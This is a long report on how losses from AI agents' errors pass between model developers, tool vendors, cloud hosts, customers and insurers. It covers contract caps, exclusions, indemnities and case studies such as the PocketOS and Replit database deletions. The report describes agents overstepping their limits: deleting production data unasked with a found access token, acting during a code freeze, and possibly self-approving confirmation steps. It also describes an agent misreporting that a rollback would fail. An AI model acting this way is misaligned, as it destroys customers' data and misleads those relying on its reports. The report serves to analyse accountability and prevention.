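# Who pays when an AI agent causes damage, and how that shapes safety incentives

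## The parties, the kinds of loss and the four ways a loss is passed on

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as running code or making purchases, with limited human approval. Its mistakes can therefore do damage before anyone has checked them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database (the live copy a business runs on). Another agent, OpenClaw, deleted the emails of a director who worked on AI alignment at Meta's AI laboratory.

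Several companies are involved in any one agent, and the loss from a mistake can pass between them, their insurers and the customer. Who bears the loss depends on contracts, goodwill, insurance policies and liability law, and affects how much each company will spend on preventing the next mistake.

### One coding agent and the companies behind it

In an invented example, a company sells appointment software to dental clinics. Its engineers maintain the software with Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, the tool vendor. Cursor passes the engineers' requests to an AI model from a model developer, which trains the model and sells access to it. In this example, the developer is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A cloud provider stores the clinics' records, and Cursor's agent can reach them because the engineers gave it an access key. The software company is the customer, and the clinics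 are the customer's clients. The deletion at the software company PocketOS, which the next section reconstructs, involved the same kind of chain of parties.

(SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced, and the tool became Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported. The published contracts keep the older names.)

| Parties | Contract between them |
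|---|---|
| Model developer and tool vendor | Yes, the developer's commercial terms |
| Tool vendor and customer | Yes, the vendor's terms |
| Cloud provider and customer | Yes, the hosting terms |
| Customer and its clients | Yes, the customer's own terms of service |
| Model developer and customer | Often none, if the customer reaches the model through the tool |
| Clients and the companies that supply the agent | None |

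Because of how developers sell their models, the customer has no contract with the developer to enforce if a model does something disastrous. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a buyer use the models to power products for the buyer's own customers, and make that buyer responsible for all activity under its account. So for anything that happens inside Cursor, Anthropic deals with Anysphere. The dental software company also deals with Anysphere, because Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, its contract for business customers, has only two parties. The agreement refers to outside suppliers of models and hosting as "Key Technology Providers" and disclaims warranties on their behalf, but they do not sign it.

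In some other arrangements, the customer does have a contract with the model's developer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock, and its *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* shows that a customer who uses certain models there also agrees to the model seller's own terms. Plug-ins add further contracts. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which cover people who sign up without a business agreement, each optional third-party service comes with its own terms.

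When a customer's Anysphere agent runs on a SpaceXAI model, the vendor and the model developer now both belong to SpaceX. Anysphere's business agreement lets its affiliates, including SpaceXAI, enforce the liability limits directly against the customer without taking on any contractual obligations of their own. An outside developer such as Anthropic gets less protection from the agreement, because the limits cover only Anysphere, the customer and their affiliates.

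Knowledge is also divided along the chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a developer who knows a model's failure modes but not how anyone will use it, and a user who knows the use but may never hear of the failure modes. No single actor, they argue, has a complete picture. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) takes the term "accountability horizon" from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues for the point beyond which a company sees little, which lies roughly at its own contractual partners. In the dental example, the customer knows that losing the records would stop sixty clinics from working but not how often the model deletes things nobody asked it to delete, while Anthropic knows how often this happens but not what losing the records would do to the clinics.

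### Whose loss it is, and how far it reaches

Suppose the agent deletes the clinics' appointment records, and the customer spends three weeks of staff time rebuilding them. That is a first-party loss, meaning damage to the customer's own data, money or business. If a clinic also loses a day's income because patients arrive at the wrong times, that is a third-party loss, because the clinic has no contract with the companies that supplied the agent. The clinic may still claim compensation from the customer, with which it does have a contract.

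Insurers divide their policies the same way. According to US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance on cyber insurance, first-party cover typically pays for recovering lost data and for income lost while the business is interrupted, while third-party cover protects the policyholder when others bring claims.

Lawyers also separate direct from consequential loss, and the distinction matters a great deal in vendors' contracts. In ordinary commercial speech, direct loss is the immediate damage, such as the cost of rebuilding the records. Consequential loss follows from that damage, such as the profit the customer loses when a hospital chain hears of the outage and drops a planned order.

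The legal test for separating direct from consequential damages goes back to *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case about a late delivery to a mill. Adams Drafting's *Consequential Damages Rider* (2022) explains that a party that breaks a contract is always liable for losses that arise normally and naturally from the breach. It is liable for losses that arise from the other side's special circumstances only if it knew of those circumstances when the contract was made. Direct damages correspond to the normal and natural losses. Some lost profits may well be direct on that test, whatever people call them, and Adams Drafting has good reason to consider the term "consequential damages" confusing.

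Contract drafters often avoid the problem by excluding some direct losses too. The law firm Weil observes that clauses called consequential-damage waivers almost always do this. Anysphere's business agreement, for example, excludes loss of data, revenue or profit "whether direct or indirect", so a customer gains nothing by proving that its deleted records were a direct loss.

### What counts as an agent's error

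An ordinary program carries out the steps its programmers wrote. If it deletes the wrong records, an engineer can usually find the faulty line and compare it with what the program was supposed to do. An agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. In Reed and colleagues' terms, the human user keeps goal autonomy, the choice of goal, and hands the agent solution autonomy, the choice of steps.

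*Acting with AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to arrange meetings and speaking opportunities around the Davos forum. The agent finds contacts, negotiates, and agrees to a five-figure sponsorship payment. The user wanted the access but never approved the purchase. The paper argues that such a general request should not authorize so large a commitment. The answer could change if the user had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make payments.

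In the dental records case, the agent had permission to do more than the engineers had asked. They asked it to repair a test copy of the database. While looking for a way to do that, it found the access key and deleted the live copy. Nobody broke in, and the cloud provider's systems carried out a valid request from the customer's own account. Cursor's software may also have worked as Anysphere designed it. Here, an agent's error means an action that the agent takes with permissions the customer gave it, but outside or against the customer's instructions.

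Hua and colleagues, who have built a system for checking agents' conduct against fixed rules, use one rule against destructive actions without permission and another against actions beyond an allowed scope. They also tie each approval to a specific action. If a user approves one email to Alice, that approval does not cover a changed message or a different recipient. An access key is less specific. It gives the agent access to everything the account can open, but a customer who hands one over has said very little about what the agent is permitted to do with that access.

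Vendors' terms mostly don't address this gap. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents covering nine coding tools and found that they treat an agent's behavior as an extension of the user's intent, however much of the work the agent did on its own. Anysphere's terms go further by making customers who let Cursor run code without manual review assume all the risks, expressly including data loss. An academic proposal, *Delegation Rights* (2026), would do nearly the opposite by treating an agent's out-of-scope actions as product failures and holding the company that provides the agent responsible.

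### From contract to courtroom

Contract terms usually apply to a loss first, because the parties agreed to them before anything went wrong. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how the law applies to new technology, treats contract as generally the primary basis for allocating liability within an AI supply chain in England and Wales. The terms determine which losses a supplier is liable for and often cap its total liability at the past year's fees. They may also include an indemnity, a promise to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party.

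The next remedy is restoration or a refund. The cloud provider may hold a copy of the deleted data, or the vendor may return some fees. Restoration is worth trying early because it is the only remedy that shrinks the loss instead of moving it, but customers often have no right to it. Anysphere's business agreement leaves backups to the customer and disclaims any obligation to recover data. After the Replit deletion, the company's chief executive publicly promised the user a refund, but Hua and colleagues point out that this depended on the executive's goodwill.

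Insurance can cover part of the remaining loss. The customer claims on its own policy, and the insurer pays if the policy covers the event. After paying, the insurer may pursue anyone the customer could have pursued, a right called subrogation. Its claim is generally no better than the customer's, so caps and exclusions in the customer's contract with that party also limit what the insurer can recover.

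Customers usually turn to liability law last, because lawsuits are slow and the contract still governs much of what a court can award. The contract can also delay a lawsuit. Anysphere's business customers, for example, must send notice of a dispute and allow 45 days for a settlement before they sue. A clinic or a patient has no contract with the agent's suppliers, so a claim against those suppliers begins with liability law. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that in English law such a claim often depends on negligence, meaning that the supplier owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm.

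Some losses are not passed on in any of these ways. Slaughter and May write that under English law, the risk of harm that arises without anyone's fault typically "lies where it falls", meaning the harmed party bears the loss, unless a contract provides otherwise. The harmed party often bears the loss even when someone else was at fault, if the contract excludes liability for it or a claim would cost more than it could recover.

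To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the deletion costs the dental software company $100,000, with $60,000 going to rebuild records and $40,000 lost in subscriptions. The cloud provider finds a week-old copy, which cuts the rebuilding cost to $20,000. Anysphere refunds $500 in fees, and the insurer pays $30,000. A lawyer advises that the most the company could win from Anysphere is a year's fees, which is less than the case would cost. The company is left with a loss of $29,500, and Anthropic, whose model deleted the database, pays nothing.

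### Who could have prevented it

A party that can prevent a loss has less reason to do so if someone else bears it. Safety incentives therefore depend on how far contracts, restoration, insurance and liability law leave the cost of agents' errors with the parties that could have prevented them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) also says that who bears a loss determines who invests in preventing it. A developer that never pays a claim still has some reason to prevent damage, since it may lose sales if its model wipes databases. A later section applies this idea as an economic test, comparing what a safeguard costs a party with what it saves that party.

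Nearly everyone in the dental example could have done something to prevent or limit the loss. Anthropic could have trained the model to stop before an irreversible step. Anysphere could have made Cursor ask for approval. The cloud provider could have delayed the deletion by a day, and the customer could have given the agent a key that worked only on the test copy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks are easiest to deal with in the model, where one fix serves every product built on it, while others, which a model developer cannot fully foresee, appear only once a particular agent has particular tools.

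*Delegation Rights* would place responsibility on the party best positioned to prevent, monitor or control the risk, though its economic model does not single out one liability rule. That principle is hard to apply when four parties could each have reduced the risk but not removed it. Making Anthropic pay the whole $29,500 would give it a stronger reason to train cautious models, but it would also weaken the customer's reason to restrict its keys and keep its own backups, which may have been the cheapest precautions available.

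## Establishing what failed: incidents in which an agent destroyed data

A company that wants to recover its losses must first work out what failed, because a claim against the cloud provider requires different facts from a claim against the tool vendor. The April 2026 data deletion at PocketOS is a good first case because two of the companies involved published detailed accounts that differ on some points.

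PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X while the data was still missing. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, replied three days later with Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

### The deletion at PocketOS

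According to Crane, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging, the test version of PocketOS's systems, when it hit a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. This required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed destructive operations. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request, and within nine seconds the production database was gone, along with the backups, which Crane says were stored in the same volume.

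Abdelwahab confirms the request and the token's broad access, but Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a more limited token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything in the account. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for a single workspace or project, but concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Narrower tokens may have existed without Crane noticing them.

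Crane dates the deletion to Friday, April 24. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), dates it to the next day. It also describes Cursor as Railway's product, which could lead anyone relying on that report alone to send a claim to the wrong company.

Accounts of the data loss differ mainly because people wrote them on different days. On Saturday Crane was working from a three-month-old backup, the newest he could recover, and every reservation made since that backup was missing. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated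 summary on the OECD's incident monitor, records "significant data loss". Based on the first-hand accounts, the data was missing for about two days.

### What the outage cost, and who did the work

Neither company put a dollar figure on the outage. Most of the harm Crane describes is extra work. He spent Saturday helping clients rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while renters arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Newer clients were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them, and Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. He also contacted lawyers. The rental companies also had to do emergency work, although they had chosen neither Cursor nor Railway.

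More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It eventually did, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, as Abdelwahab explains, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. If Railway's support staff had known this on Friday, PocketOS and its clients could have skipped much of the weekend's work.

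Neither company's account mentions compensation, and neither do the ABC News and Tom's Hardware reports that followed the recovery. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. On the public evidence, PocketOS and its clients bore the cost of the lost hours, Railway bore the cost of the recovery, and the tool vendor and model developer paid nothing. Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) examines which insurance policy might have covered some of these costs, and a later section discusses that question.

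### The safeguard each party could have had

PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a backup with a different company. A daily backup there would have limited the gap in the records on Saturday to a day at most, whatever caused the deletion. Crane blames Railway for not warning about the token and for how it designed the backups, but he also quotes a statement in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Many commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, put most of the blame on him for not checking.

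Anysphere could have made Cursor ask a person for approval before sending the request. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop actions destructive to production systems. He adds that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until someone approves its plan. He does not say in his post whether PocketOS had set Cursor to run commands without approval. Under Anysphere's terms, customers who allow this accept the risk.

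The safeguard Anthropic controlled was the model's training. According to Crane, both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules warned against destructive actions, but the model took one anyway. He concludes that such instructions are advisory and that the systems the agent connects to must enforce the limits. A single failure supports that conclusion because it shows that the instructions can fail. It doesn't show how often they fail, which someone would need to know to judge Anthropic's training.

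Railway already had the means to delay the deletion. Volumes that customers deleted through its website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab describes the software that manages the delay.

Crane proposed a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. Several Hacker News commenters objected that an agent would answer yes, or look up the confirmation request and send it too. One commenter had built systems that first return a list of what a deletion would remove, along with a one-time code that approves only that deletion. This helps if a person sees the list, but an agent could send the code back itself. A delay is more robust because it does not depend on the agent's behavior. The customer has two days to notice that the database is missing.

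Railway made that change within days. API deletions and backup deletions now wait 48 hours. Railway also promised to review how it presents the choice of token. The delay has caused minor confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer, meirelon, later reported that deletions were not working and kept retrying them until Railway explained that the volumes were still in the waiting period.

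### Replit, and customers without an audience

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was the customer in the Replit deletion of July 2025. The AI Incident Database entry cited in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) describes unauthorized destructive commands during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

Besides promising the refund, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that Replit was starting to separate development databases from production ones automatically, so that an agent working on a test version could not reach live data. He said Replit was also working on a mode in which the agent only plans and discusses. Replit supplied the agent and hosted the data, so it could fix both and had nobody else to blame. In the PocketOS incident, Anysphere supplied the agent and Railway hosted the data, and only Railway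 announced a change.

Both deletions drew a lot of attention, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the time of the ABC report. Another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported a deletion in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread that closed automatically for lack of activity. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, this customer used the same API request to remove one of two conflicting volumes and picked the one with the production data. (Nothing in the thread suggests that an agent was involved.) When the customer asked whether Railway had any snapshot or backup, an employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made on the website. As far as the thread shows, the customer bore the whole loss.

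Cooper told ABC News that the improvements Railway was discussing with Crane were already in development before the incident, so publicity may only have sped them up. Still, Railway knew by April 13 that a customer could lose a production database this way, and the API kept deleting data immediately until a similar loss was widely publicized. The reply to antjanlaban also seems to conflict with Abdelwahab's description of disaster backups for everyone. The employee may not have known about the backups, or they might not have helped in that case.

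*Formal Complaint Regarding Deletion of a Critical Project File* (2026), posted on Google's developer forum the same month, describes a much smaller loss. A subscriber whose project file had disappeared began to dispute the subscription payment. Even a successful dispute would return only the fee, so the subscriber would still bear the loss of the file. Another user asked why the subscriber had approved the deletion, since by default the tool requires users to click to approve every change.

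### The records that assign a cause

Arguments over who is at fault for a deletion are hard to resolve without records. In a July 2025 thread on Cursor's forum, *Claude Code Assassin ==> Cursor Support Hides*, users told a customer who had lost files that fault depended on whether a "prevent file deletion" setting was on. The customer answered that the setting appeared only in Auto-Run Mode, which he had not enabled. A log of his settings would have settled that part of the dispute. For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the useful records are spread across several companies.

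| Record | What it helps to settle | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's request and the project's written rules | Whether the deletion went against instructions | Customer and tool vendor |
| Approval settings and clicks | Whether a person let the command run | Tool vendor, or the customer's own computer |
| Everything the model received and wrote before the deletion | What it had to go on when it chose to delete | Tool vendor, perhaps the model developer |
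| The token's permissions and the screen that offered them | Whether a narrower token was available and visible | Cloud provider |
| The log of API requests | Which token deleted which volume, and when | Cloud provider |
| The list of surviving backups | What was recoverable, and from what date | Cloud provider |
| Staff hours, refunds and lost bookings | The size of the loss | Customer and its clients |

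The customer should save its own prompts, settings and files before anyone restarts the tool or cleans up. It depends on other companies for the remaining evidence, and it may later want to sue them, so it is sensible to send an early written request to preserve logs. Insurers have more leverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim.

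Records of where the agent was working matter as much as records of its commands. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that insurers should price liability from traces of individual tasks, because the loss depends on both what the agent did and where. At PocketOS, the same request aimed at a disposable test volume would have caused almost no loss.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

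After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession and presents it as the agent "on the record".

A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. When the agent was asked to explain the deletion, the conversation already included the rules and the deletion itself, so an apology listing each broken rule was a likely reply whatever the cause. The model has no reliable way to determine what caused its earlier choice. The commands and text it generated before the deletion are better evidence, because nobody had yet asked for an explanation.

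Agents also get plain facts wrong after an incident. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database, but he tried one and it worked. A customer who believes such a statement might give up on recoverable data or pay to rebuild it.

News reports often feature the agent's apology. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologized. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent blames its "own carelessness", an explanation that gives an investigator nothing to check.

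An agent's explanation can still provide leads. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not checked whether staging and production shared a volume. If they did, PocketOS's own setup contributed to the loss, and a careful engineer might have made the same mistake. Railway's records should show whether they shared one. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how a task in staging ended with the agent deleting a production volume. At least one Hacker News commenter treated the shared volume as fact.

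### Why businesses that deploy AI barely appear in the data

The PocketOS case is incident 1469 in the AI Incident Database, based on three reports. Few businesses like it appear in such collections. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI "barely register". Deepfakes and copyright suits dominate the early record, so the typical injured party is someone whose likeness was faked or whose work a developer used, rather than a company harmed by its own agent.

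Incident reports and lawsuits are a poor source of evidence on first-party losses. When a company loses its own database, there may be no injured outsider to complain publicly, and the company has good reason not to tell its clients. Its contracts may also make a lawsuit pointless.

*Visible to the Court* (2026), which compares recorded incidents with US federal court opinions, fits this explanation. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 261 of the incidents, or 26%, but had no clear counterpart among the opinions. Intellectual property made up 29% of the opinions, but the closest incident category had two entries. Opinions are a narrow sample of disputes, since a dispute that settles early usually produces no opinion.

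Insurance claims could fill the gap, but insurers mostly do not label them as AI losses. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet it is not in the top 20 in claims data. The insurer Allianz Commercial attributes this to claims being filed under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and to staff using AI tools without telling anyone. Michael Daum, who leads its AI claims center, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, but insurers would also see a low count if such losses were still rare.

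The counts also depend on how researchers assign roles. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, takes its definitions of deployer and provider from the EU's AI Act and has coders work from the news articles instead of the databases' own labels. Some deployers appear only as "a US regional bank" or not at all. The "upstream provider" is whoever supplied the part that failed or through which the harm occurred. For PocketOS, a coder who blamed the model would enter Anthropic, and one who blamed the token might enter Railway, so the data cannot settle what caused an incident.

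None of these collections gives the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble, so they cannot show how often agents destroy data or whether one vendor's agent is safer than another's. They also miss most cases in which safeguards worked, since a deletion that someone quickly reverses rarely makes the news. The famous cases probably also make the aftermath look better than it usually is. Crane and Lemkin each had a chief executive working on the problem within days, while antjanlaban got a reply from support and had the thread closed.

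## Reading the contracts: caps, exclusions and indemnities

Once a customer knows roughly what failed, it can read its contracts with the companies involved. It should ask, in this order, which contract applies, to whom the agent's actions are attributed, what the supplier promised, which losses are excluded, the most the supplier can owe, who indemnifies whom, and where disputes are decided. An early answer can make the later ones irrelevant. For example, if the contract excludes lost data, a high liability cap doesn't help a customer who has lost only data.

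### Finding the right contract

Suppliers often publish several sets of terms, and which set applies depends on how the customer signed up. Anysphere has terms for individual users, but an engineer who uses Cursor for a company with a business agreement comes under that agreement instead. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), by contrast, leaves employees with personal workspaces under Railway's general terms, even when their employer has an enterprise contract. If an engineer ran the agent in a personal workspace, the employer's contract may not cover the loss.

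OpenAI's Services Agreement for business customers, dated January 1, 2026, replaced the older Business Terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, override that agreement where the two conflict.

Vendors also change their terms. In June 2025, Cursor added wording that users bear all the risks of using its AI models' suggestions (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). New terms usually do not apply to old disputes. Anthropic does not apply its updates retroactively, Anysphere generally exempts disputes that arose before an update, and Railway applies new terms only when the customer renews or places a new order. The customer therefore needs the version in force on the day of the loss, so it is worth saving a copy.

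### Whose act the agent's act counts as

OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for the actions its agentic features take on their behalf. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give these features, and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. If the agent buys things, the user is responsible for the transactions and must promptly report any errors to the bank or payment provider.

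The words "on your behalf" leave some room for argument. A user who asked for a repair could say that the agent was not acting on their behalf when it deleted data instead. OpenAI could reply that the user chose what the agent could access and failed to supervise it.

The retailer Target's terms are stricter for shoppers. According to TechSpot, Target changed them on March 22, 2026, so that purchases by an agent the customer has authorized are "considered transactions authorized by you". EMARKETER's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction* explains that customers must first give the agent explicit permission for actions such as signing in, changing a shopping cart, and placing or returning orders. After that, they pay even if the agent buys the wrong item or quotes the wrong price. This one consent covers every later purchase, though a shopper may still be able to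 return the item or dispute the payment.

Other clauses date from a time when models mostly produced text. Anthropic gives the customer ownership of a model's outputs and makes the customer responsible for evaluating them before use, with human review where appropriate. This works well for a draft letter, which someone can read before sending. A deletion command that an agent writes and runs is also an output, but nobody can evaluate it unless the tool pauses before running it. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI counts outputs as "Customer Content" and disclaims liability for all such content, so it could treat a destructive command as the customer's own content.

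Anysphere's clause on code that runs without review applies only to customers who turned on automatic execution. Customers who approve each command by hand are still responsible for evaluating the risks of what they approve. Neither provision clearly covers a customer who kept manual approval on while a bug let the agent run a command anyway. That customer neither accepted the risk of automatic execution nor had a chance to evaluate the command.

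Cloud providers can hold customers liable for what an AI agent does without a clause about AI. Railway makes its enterprise customers liable for all uses of its service that result from the access it gives them, so they are liable whether a person or a program sent the request. Some hosts now mention AI explicitly. In a notice reposted on a web-hosting forum, Vercel told customers that it had updated its terms to clarify who is responsible when AI acts on their accounts, including AI tools that customers connect themselves.

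### What the supplier promised

A customer can claim for breach of contract only if the supplier broke a promise in it. Anthropic makes very few promises: it provides its services "as is" and warrants only that it has the authority to enter the contract and that doing so breaks none of its corporate rules. A customer who complains that a Claude model made a terrible decision will struggle to find a term that Anthropic has breached.

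Anysphere promises its business customers more, warranting that its service will perform substantially in accordance with its documentation. OpenAI gave a similar warranty in the May 2025 agreement. If the documentation describes a read-only mode and the agent deletes a database in that mode, the customer can point to a specific feature that did not work as described. Crane's complaint about Plan Mode, the Cursor feature with an acknowledged bug, could support this kind of claim if PocketOS had been using the mode. A breach is harder to show when the model makes a bad choice within the permissions it had, because both vendors warn customers to expect errors.

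Customers should also check whether the vendor labeled the feature a beta or preview. Anysphere and OpenAI exclude all liability for beta services, so the fee-based cap does not apply. New agent features may well carry that label at release, when their failures are least familiar.

AWS promises to implement reasonable measures "designed to help you secure" content against accidental or unlawful loss. Railway, another cloud provider, promises its enterprise customers commercially reasonable safeguards against accidental or unauthorized access, use, alteration or disclosure. Neither company promises in these clauses to stop a deletion request made with a valid key. A customer could argue that reasonable safeguards would include a delay before deletion, but winning that argument against Railway would achieve little. Railway has 30 days after written notice to correct the failure or present a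 plan. If it does neither, the customer's only remedy for breach of that promise is to end the contract.

### Which losses count, and how much the supplier can owe

The table compares the main liability terms. The OpenAI row combines its November 2026 service terms with the May 2025 text of its Services Agreement. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes the same exclusion of indirect and consequential damages from the January 2026 version. Its machine-written summary gives the same twelve-month cap.

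| Supplier | Agent's acts | Excluded losses | Cap | Exceptions to the limits | Indemnities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customer answers for all activity under its account | Consequential loss, including lost profits and data | 12 months' fees | Indemnities | Anthropic covers intellectual-property claims; customer covers claims over its inputs and prohibited uses |
| OpenAI | User answers for agents' actions and for overseeing them | Consequential loss, including lost profits | 12 months' payments | Gross negligence and willful misconduct; indemnities (cap only) | OpenAI covers intellectual-property claims; customer covers claims over its applications, its content and its breaches |
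| Anysphere, business | Customer bears the risks of code that runs without review | Consequential loss, and any loss of data, revenue or profit | 12 months' payments | Cap only: gross negligence, willful misconduct, indemnities, customer's breach of use restrictions | Anysphere covers intellectual-property claims; customer covers claims over infringing data and its breaches |
| Anysphere, individual | Same as for business customers | Consequential loss, including lost profits | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | None listed | User covers claims over misuse, breaches and inputs |
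| Railway, enterprise | Customer answers for all use of the access it receives | Consequential loss, lost revenue or profit, and loss or recovery of data | 12 months' payments | Indemnities, fraud, gross negligence, willful misconduct, misuse of technology | Railway covers intellectual-property claims; customer covers claims from its own negligence and unauthorized use |

The caps look similar, so the wording of the exclusions often matters more. Anthropic lists lost data as an example of the consequential and indirect damages it excludes, but a customer could argue that the cost of rebuilding deleted records is a direct loss and so is not excluded. Anysphere's business terms prevent this argument by excluding lost data even when the loss is direct, and Railway also excludes the cost of data recovery. OpenAI's May 2025 text gives only lost profits as an example. An OpenAI customer with a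 deleted database therefore has a somewhat better argument that the loss is not excluded, although OpenAI's disclaimer for customer content could still defeat the claim.

Gross negligence, meaning carelessness far beyond an ordinary lapse, can remove some of these limits. Under Railway's terms, it removes both the cap and the exclusions. Under Anysphere's, it removes only the cap, so a business customer that proved gross negligence would still recover nothing for lost data. Anthropic's terms have no exception for gross negligence, but their limits apply only as far as the law permits. Under OpenAI's terms, a breach of OpenAI's security measures lets the customer claim consequential loss, but only up to the cap.

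The dental software company's $100,000 loss consists of $60,000 of rebuilding work and $40,000 in lost subscriptions. Suppose the company had paid Anysphere $12,000 over the previous year. The contract excludes lost revenue, which includes the subscriptions. Anysphere would argue that it also excludes the rebuilding work, as part of the loss of data. If a court disagreed and treated staff overtime as a separate direct cost, the company could recover up to $12,000. So even if it proved a breach, the company would get between nothing and 12% of its loss.

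The business agreement caps both sides' liability, but the customer can lose its cap more easily than Anysphere can. One way is to breach the use restrictions, which forbid sending Anysphere certain specially protected data, including information regulated under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. HIPAA may well cover patient records. If an agent reads them while looking for a way to fix the database, the software company may have broken the restriction without anyone there deciding to share the records.

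### Who pays when an outsider sues

All four companies in the table indemnify business customers against third parties' intellectual-property claims. Their standard indemnities do not cover a customer if a clinic sues because an agent deleted the clinic's appointment book.

The customer's promises to its suppliers are broader. Railway's enterprise customers must cover third-party claims that result from their own negligence. If Railway hosted the dental database and a clinic sued Railway over the deletion, Railway could ask the software company to pay, arguing that the company had negligently left a powerful key where an agent could find it. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so there would be no fixed limit on what the software company might owe Railway, while Railway could in most cases owe the company no more than a year's fees.

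OpenAI's May 2025 terms have a similar effect higher up the supply chain. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to that product. A tool vendor could therefore have to pay for a suit against OpenAI even if all the vendor did was sell the tool. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about the customer's inputs and about use that breaks certain rules.

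Vendors can also make protection depend on customers using safeguards, as some do in their intellectual-property indemnities. OpenAI does not cover outputs if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features, and Anysphere has a similar condition for customers who switch off its filters. None of the terms in the table does the same for data loss, for example by offering a higher liability cap to customers who keep approval prompts on.

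### Where the dispute goes

Even a small dispute can require separate cases, because each contract specifies where its disputes are heard. Anthropic sends disputes to a single arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling binds both sides. The arbitration takes place in San Francisco for US customers and in Dublin for customers in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. OpenAI also requires arbitration, but its May 2025 agreement lets customers bring individual claims in small claims court, which may suit someone who has lost a few thousand dollars.

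Anysphere requires business customers to sue in Wichita County or Tarrant County, Texas. They have two years to bring state-law claims and one year to bring federal claims. Railway sends enterprise customers to courts in San Francisco, while its summary of its standard terms lists arbitration and a ban on class actions.

A customer with a loss like PocketOS's could therefore need two cases, one in Texas and one in California, to pursue both Anysphere and Railway. In each case the supplier could blame the absent one, and the customer might lose both. The customer would also have to pay two sets of lawyers, and the amount it could recover in each case would be capped.

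### When one product runs on another

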